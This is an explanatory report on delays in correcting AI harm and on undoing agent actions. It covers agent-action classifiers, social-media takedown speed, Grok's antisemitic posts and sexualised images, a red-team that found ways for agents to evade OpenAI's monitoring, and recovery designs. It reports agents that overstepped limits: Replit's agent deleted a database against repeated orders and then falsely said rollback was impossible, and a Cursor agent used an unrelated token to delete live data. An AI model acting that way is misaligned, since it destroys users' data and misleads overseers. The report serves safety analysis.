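Claude Code's original miss rate is 67% in this table but 54% in the first run because its verdicts varied. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three passes. The table is also a poor way to rank the products because each gate judged its own agent's actions. Claude's agent proposed far fewer forbidden actions than Codex did, which protects users whatever the gate's miss rate.

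Stating the limits reduced misses and false blocks at once, which changing a classifier's threshold can't do. Using a more capable model was less effective. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the software counts as a block. Claude Code's false blocks also rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

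Once the gates had clear limits, information about the targets, such as who owned a job, also helped. Across ten model settings tested with the same procedure, stating the limits cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of the agent's earlier commands cut it to 2%. Adding those command results didn't help when the limits weren't stated. The improvement counts against Anthropic's decision to withhold most tool results from its classifier, at least when users state their limits.

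The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode misses obviously dangerous commands. It is more relevant to users who give vague instructions in a workplace with unwritten rules, which is a common way to work. Nobody tested human reviewers on these requests. A developer who knew which files belonged to colleagues might do much better than the classifier if they read the prompt.

Yang and colleagues also reran the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated clearly in the requests, and the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Under the original requests, 13 to 54 of each product's 128 tasks had ended with forbidden changes. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but real users would sometimes leave something out.

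Some of the misses that remained in Codex happened even though its reviewing model understood the limits. In one run, the model approved 16 actions that it rated as medium risk and judged the user probably hadn't authorised. In 15 of those cases, its explanation mentioned that the effect was small, limited or reversible. The model was in effect deciding case by case whether to block an action or leave it to be corrected afterwards, and whether it chose well depends on whether someone could really have undone the change.

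## How much harm is done before a correction

Most readers of a post arrive early, not at the steady rate used in the exposure formula, so an hour's delay on the first day usually matters much more than an hour's delay a week later. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argues for counting views instead of time online, since hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour.

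### Simulating late takedowns

In *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network to measure how much exposure takedowns prevent at different speeds. They based the network on data about who follows whom on Twitter. At each step, a simulated user writes a new message or reposts one from their feed, and the message appears in their followers' feeds. Users are more likely to repost messages that are appealing, recent or already popular. About one message in a hundred is illegal, and a tenth of the accounts write most of those.

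Every illegal message has the same chance of removal at each step. The share still online after t days is then

share still online = 2^(−t/τ)

The half-life, τ, is the time it takes for half of the illegal messages to come down. Facebook's estimated half-life is 21 days, so about 79% of the messages, or 2^(−7/21), would still be online after a week. TikTok's is 4 days, so about 30%, or 2^(−7/4), would still be online. The average delay is about 1.44 times the half-life because a few messages stay up much longer than the rest.

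The estimates come from a public EU database in which platforms record what they remove and why. Truong and colleagues fitted the formula to the 2024 entries twice, and the second fit better captures the slowest removals.

| Platform | Entries for illegal content | Half-life, first fit | Half-life, fitted to slow removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93,358 | 4 days | 1,221 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 21 days | 390 days |
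| Instagram | 3,005 | 60 days | 340 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 94 days | 360 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 198 days | 786 days |

The two fits disagree because real removals don't follow the formula closely. A post's chance of removal falls as it ages, because fewer people see it and report it. TikTok's figures suggest that the company removes most of these posts fairly quickly but leaves some up for years.

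The averages also combine different kinds of material. Copyright violations make up 92% of YouTube's entries and had an estimated average delay of 276 days, compared with 12 days for hate speech. On TikTok, the average was 10 days for hate speech and 6 days for intimate images shared without consent. Platforms fill in the database themselves, and the database leaves out illegal posts that nobody has removed.

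In the simulation, takedowns cut exposure by 95–100% when the average delay was less than nine hours, but by only about 60% when it was one day. With delays beyond 46 days, takedowns made almost no difference to the amount of illegal content in circulation. All five platforms had average delays of more than a day.

When the average delay is one day, individual posts can come down much sooner or later. If removal is equally likely at every moment, about a fifth of posts come down within six hours and 37% are still up after 24. A platform that removed every post at exactly 24 hours would have the same average, but every post would stay up through what are usually its busiest hours. The 60% figure may therefore be too optimistic for a platform whose reviewers need most of a day for each case.

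The nine-hour figure also depends on how fast messages spread in the simulation. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work in which removal after four hours cut harmful content by only 55.6%, compared with 93.8% for removal within half an hour. Their own results barely changed when they varied the amount of illegal content, the number of high-risk accounts or the shape of the network. But their simulated users see posts only from accounts they follow, whereas real platforms also recommend posts by strangers, which could spread harmful posts faster.

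### What Facebook's removals prevented

Measurements of real posts are less encouraging. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) used daily records of public Facebook posts by 2,551 US news sources, some reputable and some known for misinformation. When a post disappeared, they estimated how many more likes, comments and shares it would have received, based on other posts from the same page. They call this prevented engagement.

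A total of 3,843 posts disappeared between December 14, 2020 and January 3, 2021, at a median age of 21 hours. The removals prevented 21.2% of the engagement those posts would otherwise have received. A 21-hour delay is long because 78% of ordinary posts got at least four-fifths of their engagement within a day.

Only 61 of the removed posts had gone viral, but they had collected 44.8% of all engagement with removed posts. Facebook took slightly longer to remove them, with a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements, while an ordinary post gained 7.5. Removing one viral post an hour sooner would therefore have prevented about as much engagement as removing 200 ordinary posts an hour sooner.

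After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, Facebook tightened its rules and began removing older posts. From January 12, removing posts more than 30 hours old prevented only 0.6% of their predicted engagement, because almost all of it had already happened. The removals may still have kept later readers from seeing the posts.

The study can't measure Facebook's moderation as a whole because it doesn't include posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and it missed many that lasted less than a day. Including those posts would make moderation look more effective. But some posts probably stayed up for several hours after the researchers last saw them, so the observed removals may have prevented less than 21.2%. The researchers also couldn't distinguish removals by Facebook from deletions by the publishers, though the pattern suggested that most were Facebook's.

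*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, a follow-up by Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), reports a similar result. Removing news posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement.

Late removal can still be worthwhile. University of Technology Sydney's *Government regulation can effectively curb social media dangers* (2023) describes a model by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu and Philipp Schneider in which harmful posts spread like an infectious disease. They found that moderation within 24 hours is still likely to limit the harm. This is compatible with the Facebook results, because a fifth of a large audience can be many people. In the three weeks before the Capitol attack, Facebook's removals prevented about a million engagements. They failed to prevent nearly four times as many, which a check before publication could have stopped.

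### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

A company that runs a posting bot can stop it from posting, which a platform can't easily do with its human users. When Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, xAI had to remove the posts already online and stop it from writing more like them.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update restored old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and ran experiments to find out which instructions had caused them. xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. The bot would have posted for less time if staff had paused it before running the experiments.

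About an hour after the shutdown, according to Czopek, Grok's account announced that xAI was removing the posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that the statement credited "the millions of users on X" with helping the company identify problems quickly. When a company relies on users to detect harmful posts, someone has to see each post before the company learns of it, and that person may belong to the group under attack. xAI's account of the episode gives its duration but not the number of posts or views, so the exposure can't be calculated from it.

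The pre-posting check that xAI announced in the same statement may have been a filter on finished replies, new instructions to the model, or both. It didn't stop everything. Less than six months later, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among images that Grok had posted on X. One user had simply asked Grok to replace a Reich flag with an Islamic State flag. These cases don't give a miss rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many such requests Grok refused.

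### Grok's sexualised images in the winter of 2025–26

Many more people asked Grok to undress someone in a photograph. They could reply to a stranger's picture with a request to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered image in the same public thread. In Bouchaud's sample, 95% of posts that tagged Grok for any purpose were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. The victim's followers could therefore be among the first to see an altered image.

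Image requests to Grok surged after December 31, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. The article includes two estimates of how many were sexualised, one by the newspaper and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. AI Forensics measured something slightly different.

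| Estimate by | Period | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
| The New York Times | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 images, applied to 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from December 29 | 20,000 images, applied to 4.6 million | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |

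Both totals can be right, because the Center covered a longer period and more kinds of people. Neither is a count of victims, since one person may appear in many images. The Center's 3 million may also include invented people, because it didn't examine the users' prompts. Its estimate includes about 23,000 sexualised images of children, extrapolated from 101 in its sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

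#### The company knew for days before it acted

In this case, most of the harm came after the problem was public knowledge. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on January 3 that Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers know. But a timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) shows that Musk also warned users on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences.

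X first restricted image generation on January 8 or 9, depending on the source, by limiting it to paying users. The Times estimated that Grok had been posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If that rate was steady, Grok posted about a million of them in the five days from January 3 to January 8. Pausing image requests on January 3, as xAI had paused Grok's replies in July, would have kept those images out of Grok's public replies.

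X couldn't take images down as fast as Grok produced them. Grok posted 4.6 million images in 11 days, or about 290 a minute. If a moderator needed 30 seconds for each image, X would have needed about 145 moderators working at all times to review them. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image.

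#### What the restrictions changed

On January 14, xAI announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block also applied to paying users. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by January 13–14.

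The total number of images had also fallen, so the number of harmful ones probably fell by more than the change in share suggests. But the drop can't all be attributed to the block. AI Forensics took its second measurement around the time of the announcement, several days after X had limited the feature to paying users. Before that limit, verified users had made only 22% of the images. Public anger may also have discouraged some people from asking. The remaining images aren't necessarily all failures of the block, because some people may have asked for swimwear pictures of themselves.

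The restrictions also left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still dress women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website continued to produce sexualised images of people, some more explicit than those its X account had posted. Fewer people may have seen these images because the app and website didn't automatically publish them in the victim's thread, but users could still save and share them. In June, WIRED found sexualised fakes of well-known women among Grok's public creations, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI then removed the ones WIRED had found, so outsiders had again prompted the correction.

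### What takedown deadlines can and can't do

Lawmakers have tried to reduce exposure by setting time limits for removal.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (2017), since replaced by EU law | A complaint to the platform | 24 hours for obviously illegal content, generally seven days for other illegal content |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Notice or other knowledge of the illegal content | No fixed limit; the platform must act "expeditiously" |
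| US Take It Down Act (2025) | A valid request about an intimate image shared without consent | 48 hours |

The American rule has applied to platforms since May 19, 2026. It covers AI-generated images as well as real photographs, but only if they show nudity or sexual acts, so many of Grok's bikini images would probably fall outside it. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies of a reported image, but a bot can turn one photo into any number of different images, and the victim may have to find and report each one.

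Each of these laws requires action only after a platform learns of the content. Suppose someone reports a post 30 hours after it appears and the platform removes it 24 hours later. The platform has met a 24-hour deadline, but the post has been online for 54 hours. In the older Facebook data, posts received 90% of their engagement in the first 30 hours, so even removing the post as soon as it was reported would have prevented only about a tenth of its engagement.

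Most platforms respond fairly quickly once someone reports illegal content. Truong and colleagues cite company reports in which the median time from notice to removal is under 24 hours, but they estimate that such content stays online for weeks or months in total. They conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone flags or detects the content. The EU database records the dates each item was published and removed, but not the date anyone first noticed it. Truong and colleagues recommend adding that date so that researchers could distinguish slow detection from slow action.

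Deadlines are more useful when a platform knows about harmful content and leaves it up. They also give victims something specific to demand. On January 5, a woman wrote under a sexualised image of herself, "Immediately delete this." A 48-hour limit would have done little to stop people from seeing the image that day, but it could have kept others from finding it months later. For intimate images, later exposure can matter a great deal, because a single viewer may be the victim's employer or a relative.

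The main drawback of a strict deadline is hasty judgement. A platform that risks a fine for leaving illegal posts up, but not for removing legal ones, has a reason to delete anything doubtful. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with tight deadlines, partly because platforms would have had to decide what was illegal before a judge could rule. Truong and colleagues suggest removing obvious cases at once and showing doubtful ones to fewer people until a reviewer decides. This gives the reviewer time, but it also reduces the audience for posts that turn out to be legal.

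Reviewing reports quickly doesn't guarantee good decisions. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, Ofcom found that X was reviewing reports faster, but the regulator was still concerned about how effectively X took down illegal content.

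Rules based on notice also fit posting bots poorly. AI Forensics points out that EU platform law assumes users create harmful content and the platform learns about it afterwards. When xAI's model makes an image and posts it on X, which xAI also owns, the company can check the image before anyone sees it. Some newer rules intervene earlier. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) notes that an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of those it already had, which required large platforms to assess and reduce such risks in advance.

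### When no audience reports the harm

When an agent fills in a form or changes a record, there are no readers to complain about a mistake, so detecting it often depends on the company that runs the agent.

An AI's unintended action can go undetected for months. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, one of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed that October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, which probably limited the harm.

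Even one detective believing this tip could have been dangerous. An innocent person might have come under suspicion, and police might have wasted time they needed for real leads. These harms depend on whether someone acts on the false information before the correction arrives, rather than growing steadily as a post's readership does, and two months leaves plenty of time for someone to act. That delay includes the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it took to tell the police, and better monitoring could shorten only the first part.

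Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders better than faster detection would, because agents in those tests can't reach their websites at all. It also makes the tests less realistic, and a company whose agent needs the web for its job can't cut off access.

As with a posting bot, the harm from a repeated mistake grows with the time it takes to notice it. Suppose a customer-service agent misreads a rule and issues a wrong $40 refund every hour. If someone notices after a day, the company has lost $960. After 60 days, the loss is $57,600, and recovering it means contacting up to 1,440 customers, some of whom will have spent the money. A daily comparison of refunds with returned goods would catch the error early without delaying any correct refunds.

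Monitoring can limit the harm done before a correction only if it covers the agent's work. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors every such run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

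Full coverage removes one cause of long delays, but the monitor can still miss harmful actions, and people can still be slow to respond to its alerts. In July 2025, xAI's staff knew about Grok's replies for at least three hours before they stopped the bot. An agent can take many more actions in that time, so a monitor that can pause the agent automatically will usually limit the damage better than one that alerts a person and waits. But pausing the agent doesn't undo earlier harm, such as the destruction of data.

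## Which agent actions can be undone

Whether destroyed data can be restored depends mostly on the recovery measures someone set up before the agent destroyed it. Two deletions by coding agents, on Replit in July 2025 and at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, looked permanent at first. In each case a usable copy existed, but the people who needed it either didn't know about it or couldn't get to it.

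### What recovery requires

To restore data after a mistake, a company needs a saved copy of the earlier state that the agent could not destroy. Nothing important should depend on changes made since the copy was saved, and someone with the authority to restore it has to do so.

The older a backup is, the more data is lost by restoring it. Suppose a shop backs up its orders every midnight and an agent scrambles them at 3 p.m. on Monday. Restoring the last backup removes the damage but also 15 hours of genuine orders. Some databases avoid this by keeping a continuous history. Replit now does this for its customers' live databases, which they can restore to any second within the last seven days by default, or 28 days on some plans. An error that goes unnoticed for longer can't be undone this way. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was discovered after two months, when even a 28-day history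 would no longer have gone back far enough.

A second copy is of little use if the same command or credentials can delete both. Companies often replicate data by keeping a live duplicate elsewhere, which protects against a broken disk but may repeat a deletion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a non-AI case in which Google's cloud service deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. Replication between regions didn't stop the deletion, and the fund kept its data because it also had a backup with another company.

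A full restore also erases any correct entries made since the mistake. Replit warns users to check the time they have chosen before confirming, because after a restore they can go back further but not forward. Replit also lets users look through the old tables without changing the live ones. A shop that noticed Monday's damage on Thursday could then find and correct only the damaged orders, which takes longer than a full restore but keeps the new orders.

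A restore can do as much damage as the mistake it is meant to fix, so it makes sense to limit who can start one. On Replit, people with read-only access to an app can't restore it. The person who discovers a problem may therefore have to ask a colleague, or someone at another company, to start the restore.

### Six common actions

These requirements are easy to meet for a file and impossible to meet for some disclosures.

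| Action | What makes recovery possible | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| File edit | An earlier version that the agent can't delete | Little, unless someone has used the edited file |
| Git push | The earlier commits, which colleagues' computers often still hold | Copies that others downloaded, and the effects of any software the push released |
| Database deletion | A recent backup under separate credentials | Gaps for entries made after the backup |
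| Sent email | Nothing once someone has read it, though a correction can follow | What the reader knows or has done |
| Payment | A refund by the recipient or a reversal by the bank | Fees and delay, or the whole loss if both refuse |
| Leaked secret | A new password, if the secret was a password | Anything someone did with it first |

A developer can undo an agent's ordinary `git push` to a shared project by adding a commit that reverses the changes. If a force push has overwritten the shared history, someone who still has the old version must push it back, and colleagues who have already built on the new version must reconcile their work with the restored one. Some companies release software automatically after a push, in which case reverting the code stops the faulty version from running but doesn't repair any customer records it changed.

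Restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure, but some leaked secrets can be made useless. Replacing a leaked password stops anyone from using the old one, so a company that acts within minutes may suffer no loss. There is no similar fix for a leaked list of customers' illnesses.

Payments pose a different problem because the agent may not know whether its action happened. In *UndoBench*, Sah and colleagues describe an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets an error, tries again and charges the customer twice.

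They recreated this fault in 12 business tasks in a test environment, using two small open models. When the agents simply retried, 53% of runs produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Among agents that could do the task under normal conditions, keys raised the rate of recovery from a lost confirmation from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. But only three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised the keys. In five of the others, every retry produced a duplicate, with or without a key.

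Undoing an action is also risky when the agent doesn't know whether it happened. An agent that refunds a payment without checking may send money back for a charge that never went through. If the service doesn't recognise idempotency keys, the agent needs to look up what the service recorded before it retries or compensates.

### Replit, July 2025: the rollback worked

Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs a community for software entrepreneurs. According to SaaStr, the agent issued the destructive commands after its queries returned no results, although Lemkin had told it eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

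Replit was wrong to say that a rollback would not work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of July 19: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", but his own post is better evidence that the built-in feature restored it. Lemkin had announced the deletion on July 18, so the database was apparently missing for about a day. SaaStr's later account calls the recovery successful and mentions no permanent loss.

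The Stack pointed out that Replit had already stated in its public introductory guide that a rollback reversed database changes as well as code. SaaStr says the agent had no access to the internal documentation on backups and rollback, so it had no sound basis for its answer. Its mistake nearly made a recoverable loss permanent, because a user who believes the data is gone has no reason to look for a copy, and the saved history may expire in the meantime.

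A separate test database would have prevented the deletion. Lemkin had assumed that the app had one, but the agent's development work and the live app used the same database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had begun separating development and live databases automatically, according to NDTV. The shared database may also explain why the rollback worked, because the guide described the rollback feature as one for the development environment, which also held the live data.

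Replit users can no longer restore code and live data in one step. Rolling back to one of the agent's checkpoints restores the code, the test database and the agent's memory, but Replit states that it never changes the live database, which users have to restore separately. This protects new customer records when a developer only wants to reverse a change to the code. A user who needs to return both the code and the live data to the same point in time must restore the database, roll back the code to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

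### PocketOS, April 2026: the backup was out of the customer's reach

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. By his account, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on Friday, April 24, on the company's staging system, a test copy of the product. When a login failed, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's cloud host, Railway.

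The agent searched for credentials and found a token, a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the live database with one command in nine seconds. Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the database, so they were deleted too. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

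Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored its old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The newest clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still charging them. Crane expected fixing that mismatch alone to take weeks.

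Railway restored the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that staff did so 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane confirmed the recovery in a post that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

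The restore took half an hour, and most of the two-day outage came before it. Railway's separate offsite copies, kept in case of fire or hardware failure, were safe from the agent, but PocketOS couldn't restore them or see that they existed. By Sunday the clients had spent a day working from an old database, and anything they had entered there would have needed merging with the recovered records.

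When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours and let the customer cancel. The programming interface that the agent used had no such delay. Crane noticed the agent's deletion almost immediately, so a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added a delay to the interface and now delays deletion of the backups too.

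A more limited token might have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens restricted to a single project or environment, though it wasn't obvious which to choose, and this one covered the whole account. But a token for managing the live product's web addresses needs access to the live product, so even a token restricted by project might still have been able to delete the live volume. Crane asks for tokens restricted by operation as well, which would have allowed the address changes and blocked the deletion.

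Crane also wants hosts to require a confirmation for destructive commands that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Asking for the word "DELETE" would do little because the agent could type it. The message would need to identify the volume as live. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but an approval request based on that guess would have misled a careful reviewer.

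| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | The live database and the backups stored with it |
| Why it looked permanent | The agent wrongly reported that rollback was impossible | The only backup the company could find was three months old |
| What restored it | The platform's rollback feature | The host's offsite disaster backup |
| Time without the data | About a day | About two days |
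| What would have prevented it | A separate test database | A token that couldn't delete volumes |
| What would have shortened it | Trying the documented rollback | A 48-hour delay on deletions, or a recent backup elsewhere |

PocketOS could have avoided depending on Railway by keeping a daily copy of its data with another company, under credentials that the agent didn't have. A separate copy could also help if the host goes offline, as Railway later did on May 20 when Google Cloud blocked its account, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. During an outage like that, customers may be unable to reach backups at the host, even if no one has deleted anything.

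### Building recovery into the agent's software

Both recoveries relied on features of the host, and the agent did not help with either. But some researchers have designed agent systems that prepare for recovery as they work.

#### SagaLLM: recording what depends on what

SagaLLM adapts the saga pattern, in which every step has a compensating action. For a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, for example, it pairs each flight, hotel and train booking with its cancellation. *SagaLLM* describes three sets of records that the software keeps outside the model: the bookings, a log of what each agent did and why, and a map of which steps depend on which. If the Berlin hotel booking fails, the software uses the map to find the other bookings that no longer make sense. It cancels them, drafts a new plan for the affected part of the trip and asks the user to approve it before booking again.

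Separate agents check each result against the recorded requirements, and a failed check can trigger cancellations. The software could therefore catch a hotel booked in the wrong city, which an ordinary saga would miss.

The tests, from March 2025, used planning problems from the REALM benchmark. In one, a family has to get everyone home to Boston and cook a turkey for dinner at six, then learns that the father's flight will land three hours late. Claude 3.7 produced a revised schedule that left the oven unattended, allowed only half an hour for an hour's drive, cut the time for side dishes and moved dinner to 6:30. OpenAI's o1 kept to all the constraints but added half an hour for traffic that nobody had mentioned. To correct such errors, SagaLLM returns to the last saved record of where everyone was, combines the old constraints with the new one and reschedules.

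These problems show that models of that generation lost track of constraints when plans changed, which supports keeping the constraints in a separate record. They provide little evidence about whether compensation works, because the schedules were never carried out and no airline charged a cancellation fee or refused a refund.

#### STRATUS: reverting repairs that make things worse

STRATUS, by Yinfang Chen and colleagues, is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. According to Kang and colleagues' paper on POLAR, the system groups repair steps into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken, latest first. The system scores the fault's severity and keeps or reverts the transaction based on that score. Its designers call this rule transactional non-regression.

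Suppose a service has a severity score of 6 because some requests are failing. An agent changes a network setting and restarts two servers, and the score rises to 9. The undo agent would then reverse those steps, starting with the most recent, before the system tried something else. If the score had fallen to 4, the changes would stay.

A rule like this can reduce the risk that agents experimenting on a broken system make it worse, but only if the score measures the harm. Deleting an unused backup wouldn't cause any requests to fail, so the score might not change. The undo agent also needs a way to reverse each action on its list, and it couldn't have reversed Railway's immediate delete. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, recommends rollback of agents' actions, among other practices, but notes that the evidence for these practices comes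 mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

#### POLAR: a recovery plan before the action

POLAR, the gate whose test scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business, works out the recovery plan before it allows the action, so a reviewer can inspect the plan. For example, a request to change a flight could come with the steps that would change it back and a note on which step is the weakest.

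The person who lists the undo steps also rates each one. An exact reversal scores the author's confidence in it, w, from 0 to 1. A reversal that leaves some cost behind, such as a cancellation fee, scores less:

score = w × (1 − loss)

With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81, just above the 0.8 that the gate requires. Irreversible actions score zero. Whoever writes the list sets the loss by judgement, so the score looks more precise than it is.

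Kang and colleagues describe the plan as a hypothesis because the software never carried one out in their tests. The software also checked plans against the system's current state and didn't fully simulate its state after the action. In a case like PocketOS, a plan to "restore the volume from its backup" could therefore have passed, because the backup existed until the agent deleted the volume.

The tests also don't show whether people make better decisions when they can see a recovery plan, because the gate refused low-scoring actions without asking anyone. Kang and colleagues built a version that asked the user to confirm, but withheld its results because their records conflicted. On the same simulated customer-service tasks, they tried a simplified gate modelled on SagaLLM's list of compensating actions, and it raised scores in 7 of the 18 combinations. This isn't a fair test of SagaLLM,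 because the gate was their own adaptation.

### Undoing what the agent remembers

If an agent keeps notes between sessions, those notes may need repair too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents whose behaviour depends on stored information. It finds that researchers have concentrated more on collecting and retrieving this information than on governing or recovering it, and describes rollback as the rarest capability in the cycle of managing it. The survey is not exhaustive, and it covers research, so commercial products may do better.

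The survey treats memories, records of unfinished tasks and outside commitments as linked parts of what an agent carries forward. An error can affect all three, and each needs a different repair. Suppose a fraudulent email leads a purchasing agent to store the wrong bank account for a supplier. The agent then schedules three payments to that account and sends the first. Correcting the account number repairs the memory but leaves two payments in the queue. Cancelling those two payments repairs the record of unfinished tasks, but the first payment has already left the bank, and only a refund or a claim can recover it.

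Even the memory may be hard to repair, because the agent may have copied the account number into a summary or a saved procedure. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. The company would have to trace what the agent wrote after reading the email, which is possible only if the software recorded where each note came from.

Restoring the agent's entire memory to its state before the email would remove the false number and everything derived from it. But it would also remove anything correct the agent had learned since, and could bring back a permission that someone had revoked after the email. If the restored task list no longer showed the first payment, the agent might pay the invoice again, this time to the right account, while the company was still trying to recover the first payment.

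## What waiting for approval costs

An attentive reviewer could have stopped the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. But a rule that holds dangerous commands for approval usually holds many harmless ones too. Each held action takes effect later and takes up a reviewer's time, and people stop attempting some work because they expect to wait.

Suppose the bill-paying agent needs approval for every transfer. Each review still costs 50 cents of the bookkeeper's time, but the bookkeeper takes 2.7 hours to get to it. If the invoice isn't due for a month, the delay costs nothing. If each hour of waiting costs the company $10, the delay costs $27, or 54 times as much as the review. Adding that $27 to the earlier example would raise the average loss at which a review is worthwhile from $125 to $6,875.

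Work that nobody attempts is harder to measure because it leaves no record. The best measurements come from online communities that began approving posts before publishing them.

### Post approval in Facebook Groups

In *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 8,767 Facebook groups whose leaders turned on a setting that hides each member's post until a leader approves it. Leaders tended to do this after a period of growth and a sudden rise in reported and deleted posts. To allow for that, the researchers tried to pair each group with one that had been similar over the previous four weeks but hadn't changed its settings. They found good matches for 7,341 groups and compared the pairs over the next 28 days.

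| Average for groups that turned on approval | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Published posts a day | About 80 | About 30 |
| Share of posts that members reported | 0.75% | 0.10% |
| Comments per post | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Comments a day | 402 | 233 |
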